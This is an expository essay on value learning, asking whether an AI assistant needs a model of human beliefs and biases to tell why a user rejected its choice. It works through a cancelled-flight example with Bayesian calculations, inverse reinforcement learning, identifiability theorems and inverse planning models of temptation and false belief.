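# Must an AI assistant understand human minds to learn what its user wants?

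## What can lie behind a mismatch between an assistant and its user?

An AI assistant acts on behalf of a person, the user, in tasks such as booking travel, sorting mail, writing code or fetching things around a house. Nobody can list in advance everything a user wants, so designers try to have the assistant learn it. This is called value learning, and it means inferring what people want from what they do, say or approve. The assistant will sometimes act against the user's wishes, or appear to the user to do so. Either case is a preference mismatch, and the right response depends on its cause.

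A user asks an assistant for a cheap flight, and it books a 06:10 departure for 90 euros. The user cancels the booking and books an 11:30 flight for 140 euros without giving a reason. At least five explanations fit, and each requires a different fix.

| Why the user cancelled | Repair | What to book on the next such trip |
|---|---|---|
| The user values the extra sleep at more than 50 euros | Change the learned preference | The later flight, if it costs up to 50 euros more |
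| The user wrongly thinks that no train reaches the airport that early | Inform the user about the train | The early flight |
| The user misread the confirmation and thinks the 06:10 flight has two stops | Show the booking | The early flight |
| The user chose on an impulse they will regret | Check before acting on the change | The early flight, with a check if the user wants to switch |
| The user's plans changed | Update the details of the trip | Whatever suits the new plans |

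Only the wish for sleep gives the assistant a reason to revise what it has learned about the user's tastes. In the other four cases, the user may still be willing to get up early to save 50 euros. The explanations can also combine. A user who mildly dislikes early mornings and believes there is no train may cancel for both reasons together. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unprompted, adds that a user may have no fixed preference between two options, a possibility missing from the table.

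In an essay on the pitfalls of learning values from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case, in which someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. These explanations correspond to the missing train, the misread confirmation and the taste for sleep, and as with the flight, the act looks the same whichever is true. Users can also be wrong about the assistant. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a household robot whose owner wrongly thinks it can climb a ladder to reach the good tea.

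Some mismatches are the assistant's own errors, which it can find without understanding the user's mind. It may have booked the wrong Tuesday, or overlooked a baggage fee that turns 90 euros into 150. Comparing the booking with the request and the airline's records would reveal either error. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) catalogues such errors in agents built on language models. Some agents accept a user's loose description of a device without running the available diagnostic tool. Others act on a partial match, going ahead after the user confirms one item of an order, although the user would have confirmed the rest if asked. The user and the assistant can also both contribute to a mismatch, as when the user wrongly says that no train runs before seven and the assistant plans around this without checking the timetable.

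### The price of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose the user cancelled because they believed there was no early train, but the assistant concludes that they like late flights. On the next trip, it pays 140 euros instead of 90. Ten such trips cost an extra 500 euros, which one message about the timetable would have saved. The error is unlikely to come to light by itself. The user still believes there is no early train, so they find the late booking sensible and don't complain, and the assistant can easily take their silence as more evidence that they like late flights. It may then apply this supposed preference to other decisions, for example by turning down breakfast meetings.

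The opposite mistake does less harm, at least the first time. If the user wants to sleep and the assistant mentions the train, the user loses a few seconds reading something they already knew. The harm grows with repetition, and it is worse still if the assistant treats a settled taste as an impulse and questions every late booking. So it is better for the assistant to send a quick factual message than to silently change the learned preference, but it should not argue with every choice.

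Researchers often discuss learners that mistake ignorance for preference. In another of their examples, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the closing time will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk, and will miss that they wanted a drink. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman make a related point about temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Someone smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. Similarly, a good record of predicting the impulsive flight buyer's cancellations would not show that the assistant had understood the buyer.

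### Reward functions, human models and theory of mind

The case for learning values starts from a worry about programming them. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Nate Soares, warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might fit human intentions poorly. Technical work usually represents what a person wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or outcome. For the flight, a simple reward function might start from zero and subtract the fare, plus an amount for each hour of lost sleep.

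In ordinary reinforcement learning a program is given a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way, from observed behaviour to the reward function behind it. Steinhardt and Evans set out the usual probabilistic form, which in simplified notation reads:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(behaviour | R)

Here R is a candidate reward function. P(R) is its plausibility before the learner has observed any behaviour, and P(behaviour | R) is the probability that a person whose preferences match R would have acted as this person did. The learner multiplies the two for each candidate and compares the results.

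The last factor requires an account of how people act on what they want. This account is called the human model, and it can be anything from a one-line formula to a detailed psychological theory. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP (2020), said in a conversation with the researcher Rohin Shah that to learn what people are trying to do, one has to learn how they go about it.

Most human models in use are close to the one-line end. A common one, which Evans and colleagues take as their starting point, makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power α × EU, where EU is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists this rule among the field's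 standard models, under the name Boltzmann rationality, and says the real relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of them. In the flight example, a learner that uses this rule and computes expected utility from the true timetable has to attribute the cancellation to a taste for sleep or a random slip, even if the person acted sensibly on a false belief about trains.

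A richer human model would include beliefs, and attributing beliefs to others is part of having a theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), where they defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called this a theory because mental states can't be observed directly but can be used to predict behaviour. In their experiment, they showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a person who needed help, such as someone locked in a cage or shivering beside a broken heater, and then offered it photographs, one of which showed a solution. The chimpanzee consistently chose the right photograph, which would make sense if it understood what the person was trying to do.

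Understanding a person's purpose requires less than understanding their mistake, which psychologists test for with the false-belief task. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) describes the classic version, in which a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a cupboard, his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out, and a child has to say where Maxi will look for it. Four- and five-year-olds often answer "the cupboard", which shows that they expect Maxi to act on his belief, while many three-year-olds point to the drawer.

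Theory of mind comes in degrees. The encyclopedia OECS describes a series of tasks that preschoolers in North America and Europe master in a steady order. They learn first that people can want different things, and then, in order, that people can believe different things, lack knowledge, believe something false, and hide what they feel. Children in China, Japan and Singapore learn that people can lack knowledge before they learn that beliefs can differ. The five explanations of the cancelled flight differ in how much of this understanding they require. An assistant needs only the easiest step to consider that the user might value sleep, but it must understand false belief to consider the train and the two stops. None of the tasks tests the understanding needed for the impulse, that a person can act against their own better judgement. A system could therefore pass every task and still misread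 a user who acted on impulse.

### Noticing, attributing and repairing

People tend to speak of "handling" a mismatch as if it were one skill. It involves at least three, and they can come apart.

Noticing a mismatch means recognising that the assistant's behaviour differs, or seems to the user to differ, from what the user wants. This is easy when the user cancels but hard when the user says nothing. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* includes a family of cases in which the user leaves an agent's wrong assumption uncorrected. If the user had taken the 06:10 without complaint, the assistant would have had no evidence of a mismatch.

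Attributing a mismatch means tracing it to its cause, and "diagnosis" here refers only to this ability. Diagnosis can draw on what the assistant already knows about the user. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a shopper called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. An assistant that already knows Ben hates anchovies has good reason to suspect a mistake. Similarly, if the user has cheerfully taken 06:00 trains from a city where they know the service, that would be evidence against the wish for sleep as the explanation.

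Knowing the cause of a mismatch does not always settle how to repair it. In *MindHelper* (2026), a project on robots that reason about mental states, the robot stays silent about a person's false belief while the belief is harmless and steps in once it blocks the task. When a man called David looks for an apple where it no longer is, the robot could tell him where to find it, but instead takes the apple from the refrigerator and hands it to him. When the assistant is unsure of the cause, the right response depends on why it is unsure. *Vision* suggests asking about general habits when the assistant knows little about the user, asking about the present situation when it knows the habits but the moment is ambiguous, and waiting when a sensor is temporarily unreliable.

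Diagnosing a mismatch does not settle the moral question of how the assistant should respond. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help a person to smoke if that person values smoking only because they think it harmless. The flight case is milder, and few users would object to hearing about a train, but an assistant that has found a false belief must still choose between what the user wants now and what they would want with better information.

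*BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for assistants whose users hold mistaken assumptions, makes part of this separation by scoring the assistant's inference about the user's belief separately from its proposed solution. In one case, the user sees only an error message about a missing software module and makes a request that fits what they think the problem is. Carrying out that request doesn't fix the error, because the work has to move to a different software environment. Separate scores matter because an assistant might solve the problem by switching environments out of habit, with no idea of what the user believed.

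### Three versions of the claim

Whether an assistant must understand human minds to tell the causes of a mismatch apart depends on how much understanding is meant. The claim that it must has three versions, which differ in strength.

The strong version of the claim is that diagnosing a mismatch requires a full theory of mind, meaning the ability to attribute any combination of beliefs, desires and intentions to users in any situation in which they act. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the best reason to take this seriously, although he does not put it in terms of theory of mind. He argues that to do better than its user, an assistant must know which parts of the user's behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes, so the model of human error is "the main affair". He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

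A weaker version of the claim is that diagnosis needs only a model of humans fitted to the task. Christiano allows that a simple account of error is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* similarly distinguishes learning someone's preferences over the very long term from learning that they want an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. A narrow learner may still correct errors that the user would recognise as errors, such as a mistaken belief about a train. Everyday life offers some support too, since people read each other through models that are specific and narrow but widely shared, as *Figuring out what Alice wants* points out. They therefore mostly agree about who is angry or whose judgement is impaired by drink. For flights, a model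 might need only a value for sleep, a list of common travel misconceptions and some allowance for haste.

In the weakest version, diagnosis needs no human model. The assistant notices the cancellation, checks its own work and asks the user what was wrong. This is plausible for noticing a mismatch, and for diagnosing wrong dates and forgotten baggage fees. It is harder to defend for the five explanations in the table, because the assistant has to interpret the user's answer. "It was too early" could refer to the sleep or the train. Even taking a plain answer at face value requires an assumption about people. Commenters on the forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* discuss a rule under which people may be mistaken in anything they do, but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. One commenter points out that this rule is already a model of human mistakes, and may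 be wrong. A defender of the weakest version can reply that believing the user by default is too simple to count as understanding anyone. That may be fair, but the dispute is then about how crude the assistant's human model can be, rather than whether it needs one.

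## Why does a mismatch not reveal its own cause?

The formula for comparing reward functions is an application of Bayes' rule, which can also compare the five explanations of the cancelled flight. Suppose that before the cancellation the assistant gives the wish for sleep a probability of 0.4, the belief about the train and the misread confirmation 0.2 each, and the impulse and the changed plans 0.1 each. Suppose also that a user in any of these situations would cancel with probability 0.9. The assistant multiplies each starting probability, or prior, by 0.9 and divides by the total, which is also 0.9, so every probability stays the same. The cancellation is good evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't help the assistant tell which of the five explanations is correct.

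An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Suppose the assistant now notices that the user searched for early train times before cancelling. It assumes that a user who ends up believing there is no train would have made that search with probability 0.6, and anyone else with probability 0.1.

| Explanation | Before the search | Probability of the search | Product | After the search |
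|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for sleep | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Belief that no train runs | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Misread confirmation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Impulse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Changed plans | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.2, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The belief about the train rose from 0.2 to 0.6, and the assistant now has good reason to mention the timetable.

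But the figures 0.6 and 0.1 depend on an assumption about how minds work, namely that people look for a train, fail to find it and give up. Someone else might argue that a user who is sure there is no train has no reason to search, while a user who cares about sleep will look up the trains to see how early the alarm would have to go off. On that view, the search has probability 0.6 if the user wants sleep and 0.1 under every other explanation. The same arithmetic then gives a probability of 0.8 to the wish for sleep and about 0.07 to the belief about the train. An assistant that uses these figures will book a different flight next time from one that uses the original figures, even though both saw the same user do the same things.

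More data of the same kind may not identify the cause. Suppose we ignore the search, and the user cancels early flights on two more trips. Misreadings, impulses and changed plans seldom recur, so we can assume that a further cancellation has probability 0.1 under each of them, but still 0.9 under either the wish for sleep or the belief about the train. The combined probability of the three one-off causes then falls below 0.01. The wish for sleep rises to 0.66 and the belief about the train to 0.33, so the first is still exactly twice as probable as the second. Even a thousand more cancellations would not change that ratio, because each is equally likely under both causes.

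*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same record of behaviour but call for different actions, such as booking the early flight or the late one. A procedure that uses only the record must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. At least one action will have a probability of no more than half, so in the world that calls for that action, the procedure will be wrong at least half the time, however long the record. The proof does not apply if the procedure can also use a reliable statement from the user, an intervention, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible. For example, the assistant could intervene by offering the 06:10 flight with a free taxi. Someone who was only worried about the train would probably accept, and someone who wanted to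 sleep would not.

### Planners and rewards

The taxi separates sleep from trains because the assistant takes it for granted that people accept offers that suit them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without such assumptions. They describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and limitations. The result is a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation:

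p(R) = π

The learner observes a person's policy π and tries to infer their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing from watching longer. It still has only one equation, p(R) = π, with two unknowns, R and the planner p that turns R into behavior.

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy. They then adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how much regret the assistant could face if it doesn't know the reward function. Regret is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn under a reward function and what the chosen policy earns. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that it can't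 rule out.

All learning from data faces this problem and requires some preference among the explanations that fit. The usual choice is the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and their main result is that simplicity doesn't identify the right pair. Here are their alternatives, applied to a user who cancelled because of the train.

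| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the user |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary one, with a false belief about trains | Cheaper is better | Wants the cheap flight and is misinformed |
| Ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and cancels out of pure habit |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Wanted to cancel and never makes mistakes |
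| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Hated cancelling and makes a mistake at every step |
| The ordinary planner, reversed | Dearer is better | Wants to spend as much as possible and is hopeless at it |

The three middle rows are the degenerate pairs. None of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits, because a few short instructions can build them from that pair. The instructions apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy, then add either "always follow this policy" or "give one point for following this policy". The last row reverses both halves of the ordinary pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the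 program, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite. An assistant that settled on the last row and competently pursued its reward function would look for the most expensive ticket to the destination.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner has to include facts such as the strength of anchoring, the bias by which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay. In one experiment the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The purchases don't contain the information needed to decide how much of each one to attribute to bias. If the conjecture is right, a learner that favours simplicity will tend to choose a degenerate pair over the true one.

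The result depends on the programming language used to measure Kolmogorov complexity, and in a sufficiently strange language the true pair could have the shortest program. In a note introducing Armstrong's forum version of the argument, Rohin Shah adds that the proof does not clearly extend to the other ways machine learning favours simple models, though he thinks it suggests that they would fail too.

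Readers of that version raised a more practical objection. One said that he had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and argued that this was enough to reject any theory on which he wanted the opposite of what he did. Armstrong replied that rejecting a particular theory is easy, but that a great many wrong theories are simpler than the right one, and a few obvious constraints won't remove them all. The reader suggested requiring that people be better than chance at getting what they want. Another commenter asked what would follow if human actions were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A learner with that rule might conclude that people want the terrible future. The two sides didn't agree on how many constraints would be enough, but both accepted that some are needed. The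 flight calculation also relied on constraints, because the assistant listed only five explanations, all of them about a recognisable human being, and so ruled out the anti-rational user before doing any arithmetic.

Looking inside the person does not always help either. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an observer flips a switch, and presses a different button from then on. The agent may like the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. It may like the second, and the switch frees it to act. Or the switch may change what it likes. We know the agent's whole program, yet all three accounts fit it. This matters whenever a user's behaviour changes. Someone who starts booking late flights after a month of stressful work may have new tastes, or may be too tired to act on the old ones.

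### Predicting people perfectly and still not helping them

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the formalism. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. An assistant that follows the table will act on the user's false belief about the train, as the user would have. Machine learning normally improves a model by making it more accurate, but the table is already perfectly accurate, so the assistant can't use this method to learn where to depart from it.

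The table records what the user does after somebody mentions the train, and if the user then rebooks the 06:10, a false belief looks like the cause. Drawing that conclusion means trusting the informed choice over the uninformed one. Almost everybody would, but this is an assumption about people that isn't in the table. The impulse is harder because the table covers both the user who cancels at midnight and the same user who regrets it at breakfast, without marking which of them the assistant should serve. Christiano suspects that advances in cognitive science might not help here, and might only show that the question was badly defined.

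Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case than the smoker who wishes to quit. Their smoker, Bob, would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. They still don't think an assistant should offer him cigarettes. In their view, standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning would fail to find Bob's values even with unlimited imagined situations to test him in. One reader argued instead that Bob does prefer to smoke and only believes that he prefers not to. Further observation of Bob probably wouldn't settle the disagreement, since both sides expect him to do the same things.

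Steinhardt and Evans treat this as an extreme case of misspecification, in which the true explanation is not among those the learner considers. Their simpler example is a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that the person enjoys boredom predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. The theory that the person is working towards the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person plans would bring it below 99 per cent. The learner would then favour the theory that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

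The flight example shows how confident a misspecified learner can become. If we remove the belief about the train from the assistant's list and rescale the other priors, the probability that the user wants sleep starts at 0.5 and rises to almost 0.99 after the same two further cancellations. The assistant had only a two-to-one guess, and a reason to ask, when that belief was on the list. If the user really is misinformed, the assistant is now nearly certain of something false.

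### How small errors in the human model grow

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so it matters how much error value learning can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives exact answers for the standard models. A learner that assumes people always act optimally can tolerate no error in that assumption. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are more probable, can tolerate much more. It will still work out which behaviour is best for the person, provided that the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action sometimes. If it must also rank all the worse courses of action correctly, it can be wrong only about how reliably the person picks the better option.

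Both models fail if the learner is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes or about the person's discount rate, which measures how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. The paper said that a nearly correct discount rate would presumably give nearly correct preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a measure of distance between reward functions. A distance of 0 means that two functions rank all policies alike, and 1 is the maximum. They found that no error in the discount rate is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. At that distance, the inferred preferences are almost unrelated to the real ones.

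The reason is that some changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. Along any path the additions cancel, so a person with the altered reward function acts exactly as before and the learner can't tell the two functions apart. But the additions cancel only if γ is the person's true discount rate. If the learner assumes 0.90 and the true rate is 0.91, a remainder of −0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over at each step. Φ can be arbitrarily large. Where it is 1,000, the remainder is −10, which may outweigh anything the person actually cares about.

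The same holds for the way actions lead to outcomes. In the flight example, an assistant using the true timetable assumes that getting up early will get the user to the airport, while a user who believes there is no train expects it to lead only to an empty platform. Skalse and Abate show that even an arbitrarily small difference of this kind removes the guarantee.

A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Under any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, people with almost opposite preferences can behave almost identically. This can be fairly harmless. Two users who barely care when they fly will both choose nearly at random, even if one slightly prefers mornings and the other afternoons, and a wrong guess will matter little to either of them.

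These are worst-case results, so they show that a good inference isn't guaranteed, but not how often a bad one would occur. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the trouble. If the assistant knows that no part of a trip is worth more than a few hundred euros to the user, Φ can't grow without limit and neither can the remainder. But this adds the assumption that the user's true reward function lies within those limits. People also may not discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider hyperbolic discounters, whose preference between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later can flip as the smaller one gets close. Hyperbolic discounting is a common explanation of temptation, and so of the impulsive cancellation. The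 paper shows that such a person's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to work out which policy is best for them.

### What restrictions can recover

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed the negative results and shown more precisely what it takes to overcome them. Economists have studied the same problem for decades as dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and finds that both struggle because many reward functions could explain the same choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the same concern about the reward models that developers train on people's ratings of chatbot answers. Such a model can produce useful behaviour, but the data only partly determine the reward, and identifying it more precisely requires additional environments or restrictions.

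In Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the missing piece is attention. Developers often show a person two options and ask which is better. If people choose each about half the time, the standard method infers that the options are about equally good. Xing points out that a comparison can be hard because the options are close or because the difference between them is hidden. In his model, the log-odds of choosing the better option are

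η + β × Δ

where Δ is the real difference in value, β is how much attention the person pays to it, and η is any habit of picking, say, the first option. Suppose there is no such habit. A difference of 0.2 with full attention (β = 1) and a difference of 2 with a tenth of the attention both give log-odds of 0.2, and people choose the better option 55 per cent of the time in either case. The choices reveal the product of β and Δ and neither factor alone. A user who hardly glances at the baggage terms can therefore look like one who doesn't mind paying for bags.

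Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Xing constructs an example in which A is better than B and B is better than C, and most people choose correctly in every pair. But they notice B's advantage over C much more readily than A's advantage over C, so the standard method ranks B above A. Other kinds of data can help. In a separate experiment on perception, the time people took to answer carried information that their answers did not about the size of the difference.

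A user who is still learning causes another ambiguity. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose choices improve with experience, so that their average loss from past mistakes shrinks towards zero. An observer who knows only this can infer which action the person prefers in each situation, but not how they rank the rest. If the observer also assumes that the person follows something like the Boltzmann rule, it can bound the error in the whole inferred reward function.

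Stronger assumptions can make the cause identifiable. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) considers a case where everyone ranks a set of options the same way but people differ in how finely they can tell them apart. The sharpest type can distinguish neighbours in the ranking, the next type only options at least two places apart, and so on. Each person avoids any option they can see is worse than another and picks at random among the rest. How often people choose each option then uniquely determines the share of each type in the population. This is progress on telling poor discrimination from taste, but the method assumes the list of types in advance and gives only their shares in a population, while a flight assistant needs to know about its one user. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) similarly works out when a known model of a person's beliefs is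 enough to remove the ambiguity in their feedback.

Restrictions of this sort already support useful products. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned what travellers want from 110 million trips, including how they trade distance against traffic and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. We would expect this from Christiano's exception for narrow domains. Most travellers want to reach their destination and have some idea of the roads, so a crude model of humans does little damage.

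### How people manage it

People understand one another even though behaviour leaves so much open. A friend who heard about the cancelled flight would think of the train or the alarm clock within seconds, and would not consider that the user might want to waste money and be failing at it. Armstrong and Mindermann address this apparent conflict with their theorem at the end of their paper. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so people who agree about each other's wants must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they include views about what is reasonable to want and what is a mistake.

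*Figuring out what Alice wants* gives an example of how inferring a person's motives depends on such assumptions. Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose to him. An observer would normally find out by watching how she responds when he flirts with her, or by hearing what she tells her closest friends. But this evidence helps only someone who already believes that people in love welcome flirting and confide in their friends. It is logically possible that Alice loves Bob and acts in every situation exactly like someone after his money, but people dismiss this possibility because nobody they know is like that.

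So everyday understanding is weak evidence that an assistant can do without a model of humans, but better evidence that the model can be incomplete, because people manage with patchy ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational, though some changed their minds after hearing the arguments. A commenter on Armstrong's essay thought that people read each other well only within groups of similar people, and another gave scams as an example of people misreading each other. Yet people still manage to trade, share houses and book each other's travel. An assistant could likewise book flights without knowing why anchoring is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

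## How does a model of the user's beliefs and biases tell the causes apart?

Designers can give an assistant some of the assumptions people share about one another by writing them down as a model of how a person with certain goals and beliefs plans what to do, then running the model backwards to infer the goals and beliefs from the behaviour. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, and they first used it to explain how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) describe a woman walking down a street who stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished one errand and be rushing to the next. They compare working out her reasons to vision, in which a viewer has to infer a scene from an image, the reverse of what graphics software does when it calculates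 an image from a scene.

Inverse planning starts with a list of possible combinations of what the person wants and believes, plus a rule for how someone with those wants and beliefs acts. The learner calculates how probable the observed act is under each combination, then updates the priors by Bayes' rule, as before. In the earlier flight calculation, the assistant assumed that a user in any of the five situations would cancel with probability 0.9. Inverse planning derives such probabilities from the user's preferences and beliefs.

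The usual rule for how people act is the softmax formula:

P(a | b, U) = e^(α × EU(a)) / Σ e^(α × EU(a′))

Here a is the act, and b is the person's beliefs, given as a probability for each way the world might be. U is their utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. EU(a) is the act's expected utility, the average of U over its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are. As before, α measures how reliable the person's choices are. The denominator sums over every act a′ open to the person, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann rule again, except that the person now acts on their own beliefs instead of the true timetable. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses this form of the rule, with expected cost in place of expected utility.

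Suppose the user values the extra sleep at either 10 or 90 euros. The user also either knows about the early train, which costs next to nothing, or thinks the only way to the airport is an 80-euro taxi. Let α be 0.05 per euro. For a user who cares little about sleep but believes there is no train, the early flight comes to 180 euros (90 for the fare, 10 for the lost sleep and 80 for the taxi), against 140 for the late one. With this difference of 40 euros, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, that this user will cancel. The table shows all four combinations, first after the cancellation and then after the user accepts the 06:10 flight with a free taxi.

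| What the user values and believes | Prior | Probability of cancelling | After the cancellation | Probability of accepting the taxi offer | After accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep worth 10 euros, knows about the train | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Sleep worth 90 euros, knows about the train | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Sleep worth 10 euros, thinks there is no train | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
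| Sleep worth 90 euros, thinks there is no train | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The figures are rounded. The cancellation makes it unlikely that the user both knows about the train and cares little about sleep. It doesn't separate the pure wish for sleep from the pure false belief, because the user would cancel with probability 0.88 in either case. Accepting the taxi does separate them, and after both choices the probability that the user thinks there is no train has risen from 0.30 to about 0.65. The theorem about planners and rewards still holds, but here the designer has supplied all of the planner except a few unknown numbers.

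Baker and his co-authors added beliefs to the method in stages. In their 2009 models, people saw all of their surroundings and had only true beliefs, so only their goals were unknown. In three experiments, participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where the figures were heading, and the models predicted many of these judgements well. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) then modelled how people attribute beliefs and desires together, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added what a person can see. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, models of this kind can also closely match people's judgements of each other's habits and intelligence.

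### Temptation and a closed noodle shop

Beliefs alone can't explain the impulsive cancellation, because the user knows all the facts and still does something they will regret. Evans and colleagues built a model that includes both false beliefs and temptation and tested it on people looking for somewhere to eat.

In the first scenario, Alice is walking the shortest route to a vegetarian café when she passes a donut store, goes in and eats there. She could have gone to a branch nearer her starting point if she had wanted donuts all along, or kept walking if she had wanted the café. A learner that allows only for random error has to attribute her path to chance. In the second scenario, Beth takes a longer route to the same café that avoids the donut store where Alice stopped.

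In the model, both paths result from hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience. Suppose k = 1, donuts are worth 10 to Alice, and the café is worth 20. The donut store is three steps away, and the benefit of eating at the café arrives three steps after that, ignoring the other branch. At the start, the donuts are worth 10/4 = 2.5 to her and the café 20/7, or about 2.9, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donuts are worth 10 and the café only 20/4 = 5, so she goes in.

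Whether someone takes Alice's path or Beth's depends on whether they foresee this. Evans and colleagues call a person like Alice naive, because she plans as though her later self will weigh things as she does now. A person like Beth is sophisticated, because she predicts that she would give in at the door and takes the longer route to avoid passing it.

The model represents a person's beliefs, including false ones, as the probabilities b in the softmax formula, and the person revises these probabilities as they see more. Suppose Beth's route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. If she didn't know it was closed, she may have been heading there and settled for the café, without being tempted by it. So the model treats a person's beliefs, utilities, k and α as unknown, along with whether they discount at all and, if so, whether they do it naively or with foresight. It then assigns a probability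 to each combination of these, given the whole path.

These probabilities often link one unknown to another. Under the model, Alice's path means that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, but not too much more. In the numerical example, she would not have set out for the café if it were worth less than 17.5 to her, and she would have walked past the donut shop if the café were worth more than 40. For Beth, the model links belief and desire. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her path is no evidence either way.

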